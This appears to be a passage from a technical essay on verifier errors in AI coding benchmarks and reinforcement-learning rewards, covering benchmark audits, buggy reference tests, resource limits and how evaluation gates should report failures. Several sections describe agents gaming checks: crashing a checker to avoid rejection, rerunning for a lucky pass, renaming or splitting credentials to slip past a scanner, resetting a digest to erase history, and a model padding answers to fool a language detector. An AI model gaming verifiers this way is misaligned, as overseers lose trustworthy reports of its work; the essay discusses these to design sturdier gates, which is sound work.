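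After OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, it audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, it is a share of the whole public set, although the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

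"Broken" covers errors in both directions, including tests so weak that they pass incomplete fixes. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of the benchmark as broken, so the two reviews agree quite closely on how many tasks have tests that are likely to reject correct work.

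Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of those tasks were broken, at least 7.7 percentage points of that rate must have come from broken tasks. Some of these passes were probably false acceptances, and others may have come from models that guessed or remembered a detail the task didn't disclose. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

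### A reference solution with a bug

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem to catch wrong programs that the original tests miss. The expected outputs for the added tests come from running the dataset's reference solution, so if that solution has a bug, the tests require wrong answers.

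Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes one such problem, `max_run_uppercase`, which asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution counts the letters in the current run and saves the count when the run ends. It should keep the larger of the old and new counts, but it always overwrites the old one. On the string "Aaa", this happens:

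| Letter read | Current run | Result saved by the reference | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the second lowercase letter, the reference replaces the correct answer with zero, so the test requires 0 instead of 1. The same bug affects 48 of the 102 added tests. Every correct program fails, which makes β 100% for this problem, and a program can pass only by reproducing the bug's results. Checking that the tests accept the reference solution would not reveal the error, since the tests come from that solution. Trying a few examples could also easily miss the bug, because the reference gives the right answer whenever a string ends with its longest run.

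Zhang found the problem while auditing 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Only 1,342 of them (48%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 60%) proved wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, time limits or a disputed reading of the task. One task is to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference also imposes a condition on the remaining letters, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests.

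As the audit continued, the estimated share of genuinely wrong programs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. The added tests caught many defects that the original tests had missed, but about half of the additional programs they rejected were not clearly wrong.

### Verifier defects in a software-revival suite

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes ReviveBench, a benchmark of 23 tasks. In ten, an agent restores software that no longer runs, such as a 2019 version of the molecular viewer PyMOL. In the other 13, it builds an engineering or business program from a specification. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers logged 28 defects in its verifiers, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. They had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

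We can't use the defect counts, 24 and two, to compare β with α, because one defect can affect many solutions or only a few. The search was also more likely to find false rejections, because people investigate a surprising failure, while a wrong pass looks like success. When Bhardwaj and colleagues read their own checkers and tried inputs by hand, they found more false acceptances than false rejections. In one of the two false acceptances in ReviveBench, a 134-line fluid-dynamics program got full marks for merely evaluating formulas printed in the specification. This misled the developers, who had to withdraw an earlier claim about what the task showed.

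Some of the false rejections came from thresholds that no agent could meet by following the instructions. Suppose a specification prescribes a numerical method that is accurate to 1%, but the verifier allows an error of only 0.1%. Every faithful solution fails, while an agent that ignores the instructions and uses a more accurate method might pass. Running the reference solution through the verifier may not reveal the problem, because the reference can be built on the same assumptions as the verifier.

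Liu, Dai and colleagues therefore added what they call an achievability probe. They solve each case with the method the specification prescribes and record the resulting error. The first time they did this, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet. They also deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

They also look for solutions that agree with each other but not with the reference. Three models produced the same foreign-currency amounts, which the verifier rejected, but the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined. This check takes little extra work because it uses existing runs, but models can share a mistake, so agreement is only a reason to investigate. In another case, four solutions agreed on a number that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The numbers differed because the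 benchmark measured the area of a self-crossing shape in two different ways.

### How repairs changed Terminal-Bench scores

The SWE-bench audits identify faulty tasks but don't measure how much repairing them would change the scores. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Benchmarks as Software* for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They repaired 28 tasks, released the result as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions.

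Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.958), and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the old verifiers had rejected valid solutions. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few tasks, as they were with checking programs written by models.

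The two weakest agents, however, scored lower on the repaired version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and they rarely solved them, and because some repairs made the tests stricter.

An earlier version of the study, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, estimates the wasted effort. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts went to work that version 2.1 "verifies as solvable". Some of those attempts may have been wrong, since an agent can fail a solvable task through its own mistakes.

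Some repairs keep the test and change the instructions instead. In one task, agents had to speed up a database query, and the verifier rejected any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, a rule the instructions did not mention. The repair added the rule to the instructions. Agents that had changed the file now have to try again, whereas developers can regrade existing solutions when only the verifier changes. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show users whether they need to rerun agents or only regrade solutions.

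### Memory and time limits

A solution can also fail because of the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from those on the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system treated each task's recommended memory as both the guaranteed amount and a hard limit, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system was more lenient.

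Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six resource settings, including these:

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway, so the 5.8% is not a rate of false rejection. For the same reason, tripling the allowance did not clearly raise the score, though it prevented nearly two thirds of the errors. Raising the allowance further cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4, so at least half of that gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes. Anthropic found that the additional resources let agents use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software libraries.

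A tight memory limit can cause false rejections when it isn't part of the task. A solution that needs too much memory is defective if the program has to run on a small device, but it may be correct if the limit only reflects the machine the evaluator happened to use. Anthropic also tested 227 SWE-bench problems, which need fewer resources, ten times each. Giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

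Time limits can have larger effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent software. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits by up to 32 times, most of the difference disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The slower combination of model and software could often do the work if given more time.

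Memory limits affect scores about as much as ordinary variation between runs does, while time limits can have much larger effects. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that a single-run score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers select. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but not the effect of a memory limit that stays the same in every run, so two laboratories could each report a precise average and still disagree because their machines differ.

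Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher hard limit. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators used matching setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its resource limits and allows eight hours for every task, so the best models now rarely time out. The score measures capability more cleanly but no longer shows much about speed, which a company paying for an agent may also care about.

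### When the verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model writes several solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if the verifier passes it and 0 if the verifier refuses it, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The expected rewards are

correct solution: 1 − β  
incorrect solution: α

The difference between them is

J = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

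A perfect verifier has J = 1. With β = 15% and α = 5%, as in the benchmark example above, J is 0.80. If two benchmarked agents face these same error rates, the gap between their measured scores is 0.80 times the true gap.

*Checking the Checkers* shows how J enters a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each solution with the average of its group. If a share p of the model's solutions is correct, the average expected reward is

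p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + Jp

A correct solution's expected reward is J(1 − p) above this average, and an incorrect one's is Jp below it. Both differences are J times what they would be with a perfect verifier. With uniform errors, training therefore still favours correct solutions on average if α + β is below 1, but more weakly. If α + β is above 1, it favours incorrect ones. Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of these differences but not their direction.

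Random false rejections also add noise. Two equally good solutions may receive rewards of 1 and 0, and training then favours the first. But if every correct solution has the same chance of rejection, these accidental preferences tend to cancel out over many problems, and the main harm is slower learning.

False rejections do the most harm when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each problem and 5% of its solutions are correct. A perfect verifier would reward at least one solution in 34% of groups. With β = 40% and no false acceptances, this falls to 22%. In the other groups, every solution receives zero reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. *TinyV* (2025), a study of answer checking in mathematics, likewise reports that false rejections made training less efficient, particularly early on, by removing some of the few informative rewards.

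### Errors tied to one kind of answer

The cancellation fails when the verifier refuses one kind of correct answer and accepts another. Suppose that a model writes half of its correct answers in style A and half in style B. One verifier refuses correct answers at random half of the time, while another refuses only those in style B. Both have β = 50% and α = 5%, but they give very different expected rewards:

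| Answer | Random verifier | Verifier that refuses style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, style A | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct, style B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the second verifier, a correct answer in style B earns less than an incorrect answer, so the model learns to avoid style B. β then falls towards zero even though nobody has repaired the verifier, and a developer who watched only β during training might think the problem had gone away. The harm is probably small if A and B are two ways of formatting a number, but it is more serious if B is the only good approach to certain problems.

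*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme version, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then began to improve. An OLMo model instead added repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. In both cases, the verifier delayed training without ruining it, because the models could find some form of correct answer that it accepted. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, training on that area plateaus at best.

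A test suite built from a buggy reference solution can train a model to reproduce the bug. If a developer used the added tests for `max_run_uppercase` as the reward, every correct program would earn 0 and a program that reproduced the bug would earn 1. The model would learn nothing from the problem until one of its programs reproduced the bug, and training would then start to teach it the bug.

### Training experiments on false rejection

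The best evidence that false rejections do little harm comes from experiments with random errors. Zhang cites Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who randomly flipped verdicts in both directions and found little loss with error rates up to 15%. If α and β are both 15%, J is 0.7, so the result fits the algebra above. However, they drew new errors on each pass through the training data, so a correct solution rejected once could be rewarded later, whereas a faulty test rejects it every time. Plesner and colleagues note that real verifiers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

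Zhang tested persistent errors by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five used the added tests. The original tests pass more wrong programs, while the added ones include faults such as the `max_run_uppercase` bug. On 292 other problems, the models trained with the added tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

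This suggests that the choice of suite made little difference, but it is weak evidence about false rejection. The experiment was designed to study false acceptance, and the two suites differ in both kinds of error. The added tests were also used to grade the final models, so any faults in them could affect the results. Training raised scores on unseen MBPP problems by less than 3 points, which left little room for the two rewards to produce different models. Larger models and longer training might give a different result.

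False rejections are common in mathematics because simple checkers compare the form of an answer as well as its value. A checker might refuse 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. *TinyV* adds a small language model to a rule-based checker to recover correct answers that the rules miss, and reports more effective training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar method, in which a small model reviews only the answers that the rules refused. Because either checker can pass an answer, this works well only if the small model rarely accepts wrong ones.

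The appeals also give an estimate of β, which the developer can use to correct the training signal. The simplest correction would replace the reward r with

(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

The expected value is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as with a perfect verifier. But this also magnifies the noise. When J is 0.5, it doubles both the signal and the random variation in the rewards.

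Such a correction doesn't help much with errors tied to one style, because it applies the same β to every answer. In the example with styles A and B, it would give a correct answer in style B a reward of −0.11, which is still below the expected reward of 0 for an incorrect answer. An appeal can fix this because it changes the verdict on the answers the first checker got wrong.

Developers could also avoid false rejections by dropping questions whose answers are hard to check, but this could leave the model weak at those questions. *TinyV* found that models trained on questions with easily verifiable answers did poorly on questions whose answers are harder to verify.

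## How a gate should report a failure

A single red result can mean that the work is defective, but it can also mean that the checker broke, the budget ran out or the request duplicated an earlier one. Each needs a different response:

| What happened | Who should act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The output has a defect | The agent | Repair the output |
| The checker broke | The gate's owner | Repair or rerun the checker and leave the output alone |
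| The budget ran out | Whoever sets the budget | Decide whether the work deserves more |
| The request was a duplicate | Nobody | Use the result of the first request |

Some gates return the same verdict for different kinds of failure. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a gate that checks whether an AI research agent ran the experiment it reports. The gate looks up the experiment in MLflow, a system for recording experiments. If MLflow does not respond, the gate returns "verification failed", the same verdict it returns when the experiment does not exist. The attached message mentions the outage, but a program that reads only the verdict will treat a server problem as a false claim.

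The platform in *Agent Mesh* ended work in the same way whether a repair had stalled, had run out of budget or duplicated one already under way. The platform reserves each repair in a database designed to accept only one reservation for the same failure and repair method, so it was correct to refuse the duplicate. But it reported the refusal as a fatal failure, which made the protection look like a breakdown. Jarmak recommends giving a repeated operation the same identity as the original, so that the receiving system can recognise it and return the earlier result.

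A report of an exhausted budget can also hide a broken setup. Bhardwaj and colleagues use "halt" for an agent that has used up its attempts and "error" for a gate that could not judge the work. One of their tasks halted in every run because the surrounding software withheld a setting that the agent's program needed. The program exited each time without doing anything, but the "halt" result suggested that the agent had tried four times and failed. A budget report should therefore include evidence that the agent made an attempt. Their log now records for each entry whether the agent ran.

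### Deciding by who owns the file

Gates in Bhardwaj and colleagues' system return pass, reject or incapacity, where incapacity means that the gate could not form an opinion. The hard part is choosing between the last two, since an unreadable file looks the same whoever was responsible for it. They decide by ownership:

1. Before the run, the task's author lists the files that the agent may not change, such as the checker's code and its reference data. Every other file in the workspace belongs to the agent.
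2. After each turn, the software looks for changes to the protected files. If it finds any, it ends the run without consulting the gate.
3. If the gate completes its evaluation, it returns pass or reject.
4. If a protected file is missing or unreadable, or the command that started the gate was malformed, the gate returns incapacity and the run ends with an error.
5. If the agent's own file is empty or unreadable, the gate may not return incapacity. It should reject the file, and the agent can try again.

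The author needs the list anyway to prevent tampering, so the rule takes little extra work. It also means nobody has to guess why something failed. Sorting failures by how serious they look would not work, because the same crash can be either party's fault.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, some failures involve no file. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow incapacity only for the two causes in step 4, and a network outage is neither. This rarely matters in their catalogue, where nearly all the gates work offline, but most CI systems would need to extend the rule. A natural extension is to treat the network and test machines, like protected files, as the gate owner's property.

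The second weakness is that the owner of a file isn't always at fault. Suppose the agent submits a valid file containing an unusual character, and the checker crashes while reading it. Under the rule this counts as a rejection, because the file belongs to the agent. The agent will then probably remove the character and make correct work worse. The rule therefore causes some false rejections, but an agent can't easily manipulate the decision.

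### Tying a verdict to what the verifier judged

Jarmak also uses three results: accepted, rejected and indeterminate. Indeterminate covers more problems than incapacity does. Jarmak's examples of worthless verdicts include a test suite that timed out on an overloaded machine, a style check that ran on an old copy of the code, and a model judge that received only part of a change. None of these verdicts is evidence about the code, but only the timeout looks like a failure of the checker. The style check and the model judge can even return a pass.

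Jarmak therefore ties each verdict to a specific version of the output, a specific version of the verifier and a specific environment. A reader can then see, for example, that the style check ran on Monday's code and missed the change the agent submitted on Tuesday. An indeterminate result leads to another verification instead of a rejection, so the agent has nothing to repair.

A recorded verdict never changes. If the agent edits a rejected output, the new version gets a new identity and its own verdict, so a later pass can't overwrite an earlier failure. Travis CI overwrote the earlier result whenever a developer restarted a build.

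An indeterminate result should still block the work. In Jarmak's review pipeline, the check fails if its configuration is missing, because an empty set of rules would accept everything. "Indeterminate" would be a more accurate label than "failed" in that case, since the developer's change did not cause the problem.

*Agent Mesh* proposes four separate refusals: rejected by the gate, stalled, out of budget, and suppressed as a duplicate. None of them covers a broken checker, so the probe that recognised only one way to log in would still have reported "rejected by the gate". But neither of the other two gate verdicts covers duplicates. The designs are largely complementary, and a team could use the three gate verdicts to judge work and add separate refusals for work that never reached the gate.

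| Source | Results or rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Pass, reject, incapacity | Built and released |
| Jarmak | Accepted, rejected, indeterminate, with versions | Recommended practice |
| *Agent Mesh* | Four separate refusals | Specified but not built |
| *Agent Mesh* | Setting conflicting results aside | Running, with no reported outcome |

### Rerunning the verifier or setting the evidence aside

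Jarmak and *Agent Mesh* disagree about how to handle a verifier that may be unreliable. Jarmak would rerun it and record each attempt. The *Agent Mesh* platform labels every result with three digests, short codes computed from the contents of the workspace, the software environment and the definition of the check. If two results have the same digests but different outcomes, the platform quarantines both as evidence and does not retry.

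Shaikh and colleagues argue that an unreliable test gives bad information to everything that depends on it, including the stall detector and the rule that assigns failures to components. They also argue that an agent restarted from a saved point may act differently the second time. This second point is a good argument against rerunning an agent, but a weaker one against rerunning a fixed verifier on unchanged output.

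A test can fail on a correct patch because a server it has to contact is briefly unavailable, or on a defective patch because two processes sometimes overwrite each other's data.

| | Network timeout, correct patch | Race condition, defective patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun and record | The patch passes once the server recovers | A lucky pass may release the defect |
| Quarantine | The patch waits for new evidence | A lucky pass does not release the defect |

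Rerunning is better for the timeout, and quarantine is better for the race condition. Jarmak's approach can handle both if someone classifies the first failure correctly. The timeout is indeterminate, so it justifies a rerun. The race condition produces a valid rejection, and repeating the check to get rid of it would be what Jarmak calls "score-shopping". However, a race condition can also leave two processes waiting for each other until the test times out, and the log then looks much like that of an outage.

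Quarantine applies only when two results conflict, so it requires a second run. If the server is down during both runs or the verifier is consistently wrong, the results agree and quarantine doesn't apply. When the results do conflict, quarantine doesn't show whether the code or the test is at fault.

Running the same test without the patch can help show whether the patch caused a failure. Suppose the test failed in 3 of its last 412 runs on unchanged code. After a first failure with the patch, the gate reruns the test five times with the patch, and it fails twice more. If the patch made no difference and the runs were independent, at least two failures in five would happen about once in 2,000 tries, so the patch is the likely cause. An outage could also produce two failures, so the gate should run the test on the unchanged code during the same period to check whether it fails there too.

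A reasonable procedure combines the two approaches:

1. Keep the first result, whatever happens later.
2. If the log shows that the check could not run properly, mark the result indeterminate and rerun after a delay, up to a fixed limit.
3. If the check ran and the output failed it, mark the result rejected. Further runs can help with the diagnosis, but one pass does not cancel the failure.
4. If results conflict, compare runs with and without the change. Send the problem to the test's owner if both versions fail at similar rates, and to the agent if only the changed version fails.

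The gate should also carry this history over to the agent's next submission. Otherwise the agent could add a blank line to the code, which changes the workspace digest, and start again with no conflicting results on record.

### When "indeterminate" misleads

A third verdict can hide problems if checkers use it too freely. Before they adopted the ownership rule, Bhardwaj and colleagues had 24 checkers that reported incapacity when the agent's file was empty or malformed. An agent that wrote a broken data file could easily have fixed it, but the system ended the run instead of returning the error message to the agent.

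The same mistake caused the 84 missing verdicts among their 233 edited files. Seven tasks had no verdicts left, and α looked perfect for the remaining files.

In these cases the checkers had detected that the files were bad, so counting the 84 as rejections would not have raised α. But reporting α as zero hid how little evidence supported it. If all 84 were among the 171 damaging edits, as the description suggests, only 87 edits were left. Zero errors in 87 trials puts the 95% upper bound on α at 4.2%, compared with 2.2% for 171 trials.

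Missing verdicts can hide real errors too. The program that measured the gates could at first run only one kind of gate, and it omitted 24 tasks with other kinds from the results without recording even an error. Once Bhardwaj and colleagues included those tasks, they found a gate that accepted an empty financial ledger because its debits and credits were both zero.

Leaving out missing verdicts also lowers β, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro's checking programs (from 36% to 25%). A team should publish both figures, because the lower one measures the checker's judgment, while the higher one includes the missing verdicts that also affect people and agents using the gate.

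Indeterminate results must not count as passes either. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes a method for auditing whether software follows its declared rules for treating two things as the same. The method requires cases that an auditor could not decide to be reported separately from passes, since otherwise a system that nobody can examine would appear to meet the rules. It also requires a concrete counterexample for every "fail" verdict, which is a good standard for gates to follow where possible.

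### Crashing the checker

An agent must not be able to turn a rejection into an indeterminate result by submitting a file that crashes the checker. If the gate released indeterminate work, the agent could use crashes to get any defect through. Even if the gate blocked the work, the agent might gain extra attempts or a better score. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes the checker on 30 of the other 40. A benchmark that leaves out indeterminate results would report a success rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%.

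The ownership rule prevents this by counting a problem with the agent's file as a rejection. The rule does not fully cover an output that makes the checker run forever, because its proof assumes that every gate eventually finishes. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid a repair to test one of their own checks, the program never stopped running. With a time limit, the timeout would have looked exactly like an infrastructure problem.

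After a crash or timeout, the gate can immediately run the same checker on an output known to be correct. If the checker fails again, it or its environment is probably at fault, and the gate should report the result as indeterminate. If the known-correct output passes, the agent's output probably caused the problem, and the gate should reject it. The gate's owner should still see the crash, because a checker that crashes on legal input needs repair. This test isn't conclusive, because a brief outage may end between the two runs. However, an agent can't influence the known-correct output if the file is protected.

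### A sample report

A report on a flaky failure might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Mainly useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Indeterminate; the patch remains blocked | Everyone |
| Failing check | `receipt_email_arrives`: no reply from the test mail server in 30 seconds | Agent and gate's owner |
| Other checks | 198 passed, 1 did not run | Agent and auditor |
| History on unchanged code | 19 failures in 412 runs over 14 days, including 6 in the past hour | Gate's owner |
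| Attempts | Timed out at 10:02 and 10:17; one more allowed | Gate's owner and auditor |
| Versions | Patch 7f3a, test suite 2.8.1, environment 5c19 | Auditor |
| Party expected to act | Owner of the test mail server | Gate's owner |
| Permitted next step | Agent: leave the patch unchanged and do other work. Gate: rerun this check at 10:45, then refer it to the server's owner if it fails again. | Agent |

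The test normally fails about 5% of the time, so two independent failures in a row would be rare. The six recent failures on unchanged code suggest an outage, which is why the gate waits before the last attempt. Without the history, an agent might reasonably assume its patch had broken the email feature.

A failure report should also show which of the other checks passed and which never ran. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) recommends recording whether each check found a problem, ran and found none, or did not run. If the report records only whether a check found a problem, a reader can easily mistake a skipped check for a pass.

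A failure report should also give the reason for the refusal, which is often missing. In the system that *Hard-Gate Candidacy* examines, a vision model judges each build and lists any issues it found. The list was empty for 32.5% of its rejections. Some of these rejections may have been justified, but neither an agent nor a person reviewing them could have known what to fix.

### What the agent should see

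An agent needs to know which requirement its work failed to meet and where, but not exactly how the gate detects a violation. One gate in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue checked source code for passwords and other credentials. Agents that had not seen the checker found they could get a credential past it by renaming `password` to `passwd` or splitting the credential into two pieces that the program later joined. If the gate had reported "found the word `password` on line 12", renaming the variable would have been an obvious repair. A safer message would be "line 12 contains a credential, and the task requires credentials to stay out of the source code".

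The same applies to hidden test inputs, expected outputs and numerical limits that aren't part of the task. If a message includes the exact expected output, an agent can write it straight into the program. If the expected output is wrong, a detailed message can also lead the agent to damage correct code, as Chen and colleagues' experiment showed.

Whether a gate should tell an agent about a check's history of flakiness is a judgment call. The history can stop the agent from trying to fix working code, but an agent that knows a test often fails on correct code may also dismiss a failure caused by a real defect. One solution is to give the agent only the verdict and the permitted next step, and to give the detailed history to the gate's owner and any agent responsible for diagnosing the failure.

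Withholding the rules themselves from the agent would be a mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues had seven copies of the code that assembles an agent's instructions, and two omitted the list of forbidden actions. An agent instructed by either of those two could break a rule it had never been given and lose an attempt when the gate refused the result.

Even a bare pass or fail gives the agent some information if it can keep trying. As with repeated runs, the chance of a false acceptance grows with each attempt. If a gate passes 5% of defective outputs and its verdicts are independent, it will pass at least one of ten different defective versions about 40% of the time. That rate could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal what the gate overlooks. Two systems can therefore issue the same "pass" for work of quite different quality if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten.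 The report on a passed output should also include the number of earlier submissions.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to reconstruct the decision later, often without access to the original machine. Bhardwaj and colleagues' log stores the command that started the gate, its exit code and the end of its output. Each entry also contains a digest of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. No later entry protects the last one, so the auditor also needs a copy of its digest stored where the run can't change it.

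The software around the gate should fill in these fields, not the gate or the agent. In one version of the system, the log took the gate's identity from the gate itself, so a faulty or dishonest gate could have entered another gate's name, and the chain of digests would have preserved it.

Detailed logs can also expose private information. File paths often include a person's account name, and test output may include customer data. In this system the software has to remove such details before it writes an entry, because editing it later would look the same as tampering.

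### Totals to publish over time

Individual reports do not show whether a gate is getting better or worse. For that, a team needs to publish regular totals, such as these for a hypothetical month:

| Total | Example |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,000, of which 1,500 passed |
| Refusals by cause | 420 rejected, 50 indeterminate, 20 out of budget, 10 duplicates |
| Rejections later reversed | 18 of 120 reviewed at random |
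| β on the known-correct set | 1 of 300 (0.3%; 95% interval 0.1% to 1.9%) |
| Outcome of indeterminate results | 38 later passed, 7 later rejected, 5 unresolved |
| Cost per reversed rejection | $35, excluding delay |

The number of reversals means little without the number of reviews. If the team had reviewed only the rejections that agents appealed, 18 reversals could mean that the gate rarely makes mistakes or that agents rarely appeal. Because the team reviewed a random sample, it can estimate that about 15% of the 420 rejections, or 63, were wrong.

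If nearly all the passed outputs were correct, 63 wrong rejections would mean a β of about 4%. That is well above the 0.3% estimated from the known-correct set, and above the upper end of that estimate's interval. The set probably lacks some kinds of correct work, so the team should add the 18 wrongly rejected outputs to it before testing the next version of the gate.

The team should break these figures down by check, because a low total can hide a broken checker. For example, 45 of 50 indeterminate results among 2,000 submissions could come from one checker that never returned a verdict. A breakdown by task would have immediately exposed the seven tasks without verdicts in Bhardwaj and colleagues' measurements. The team should also look for misfiled rejections when indeterminate results rise suddenly after a checker is updated.

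The cost per reversed rejection should include the reruns, agent turns, human time and any damage to working code. This average can fall simply because the gate has started making many cheap mistakes, so the team should multiply it by the estimated number of wrong rejections. Here the total is about $2,200 a month (63 × $35). It leaves out the cost of delay and any wrong rejections that the reviewers failed to recognise, but the gate's owner can compare it with the cost of repairing the gate.
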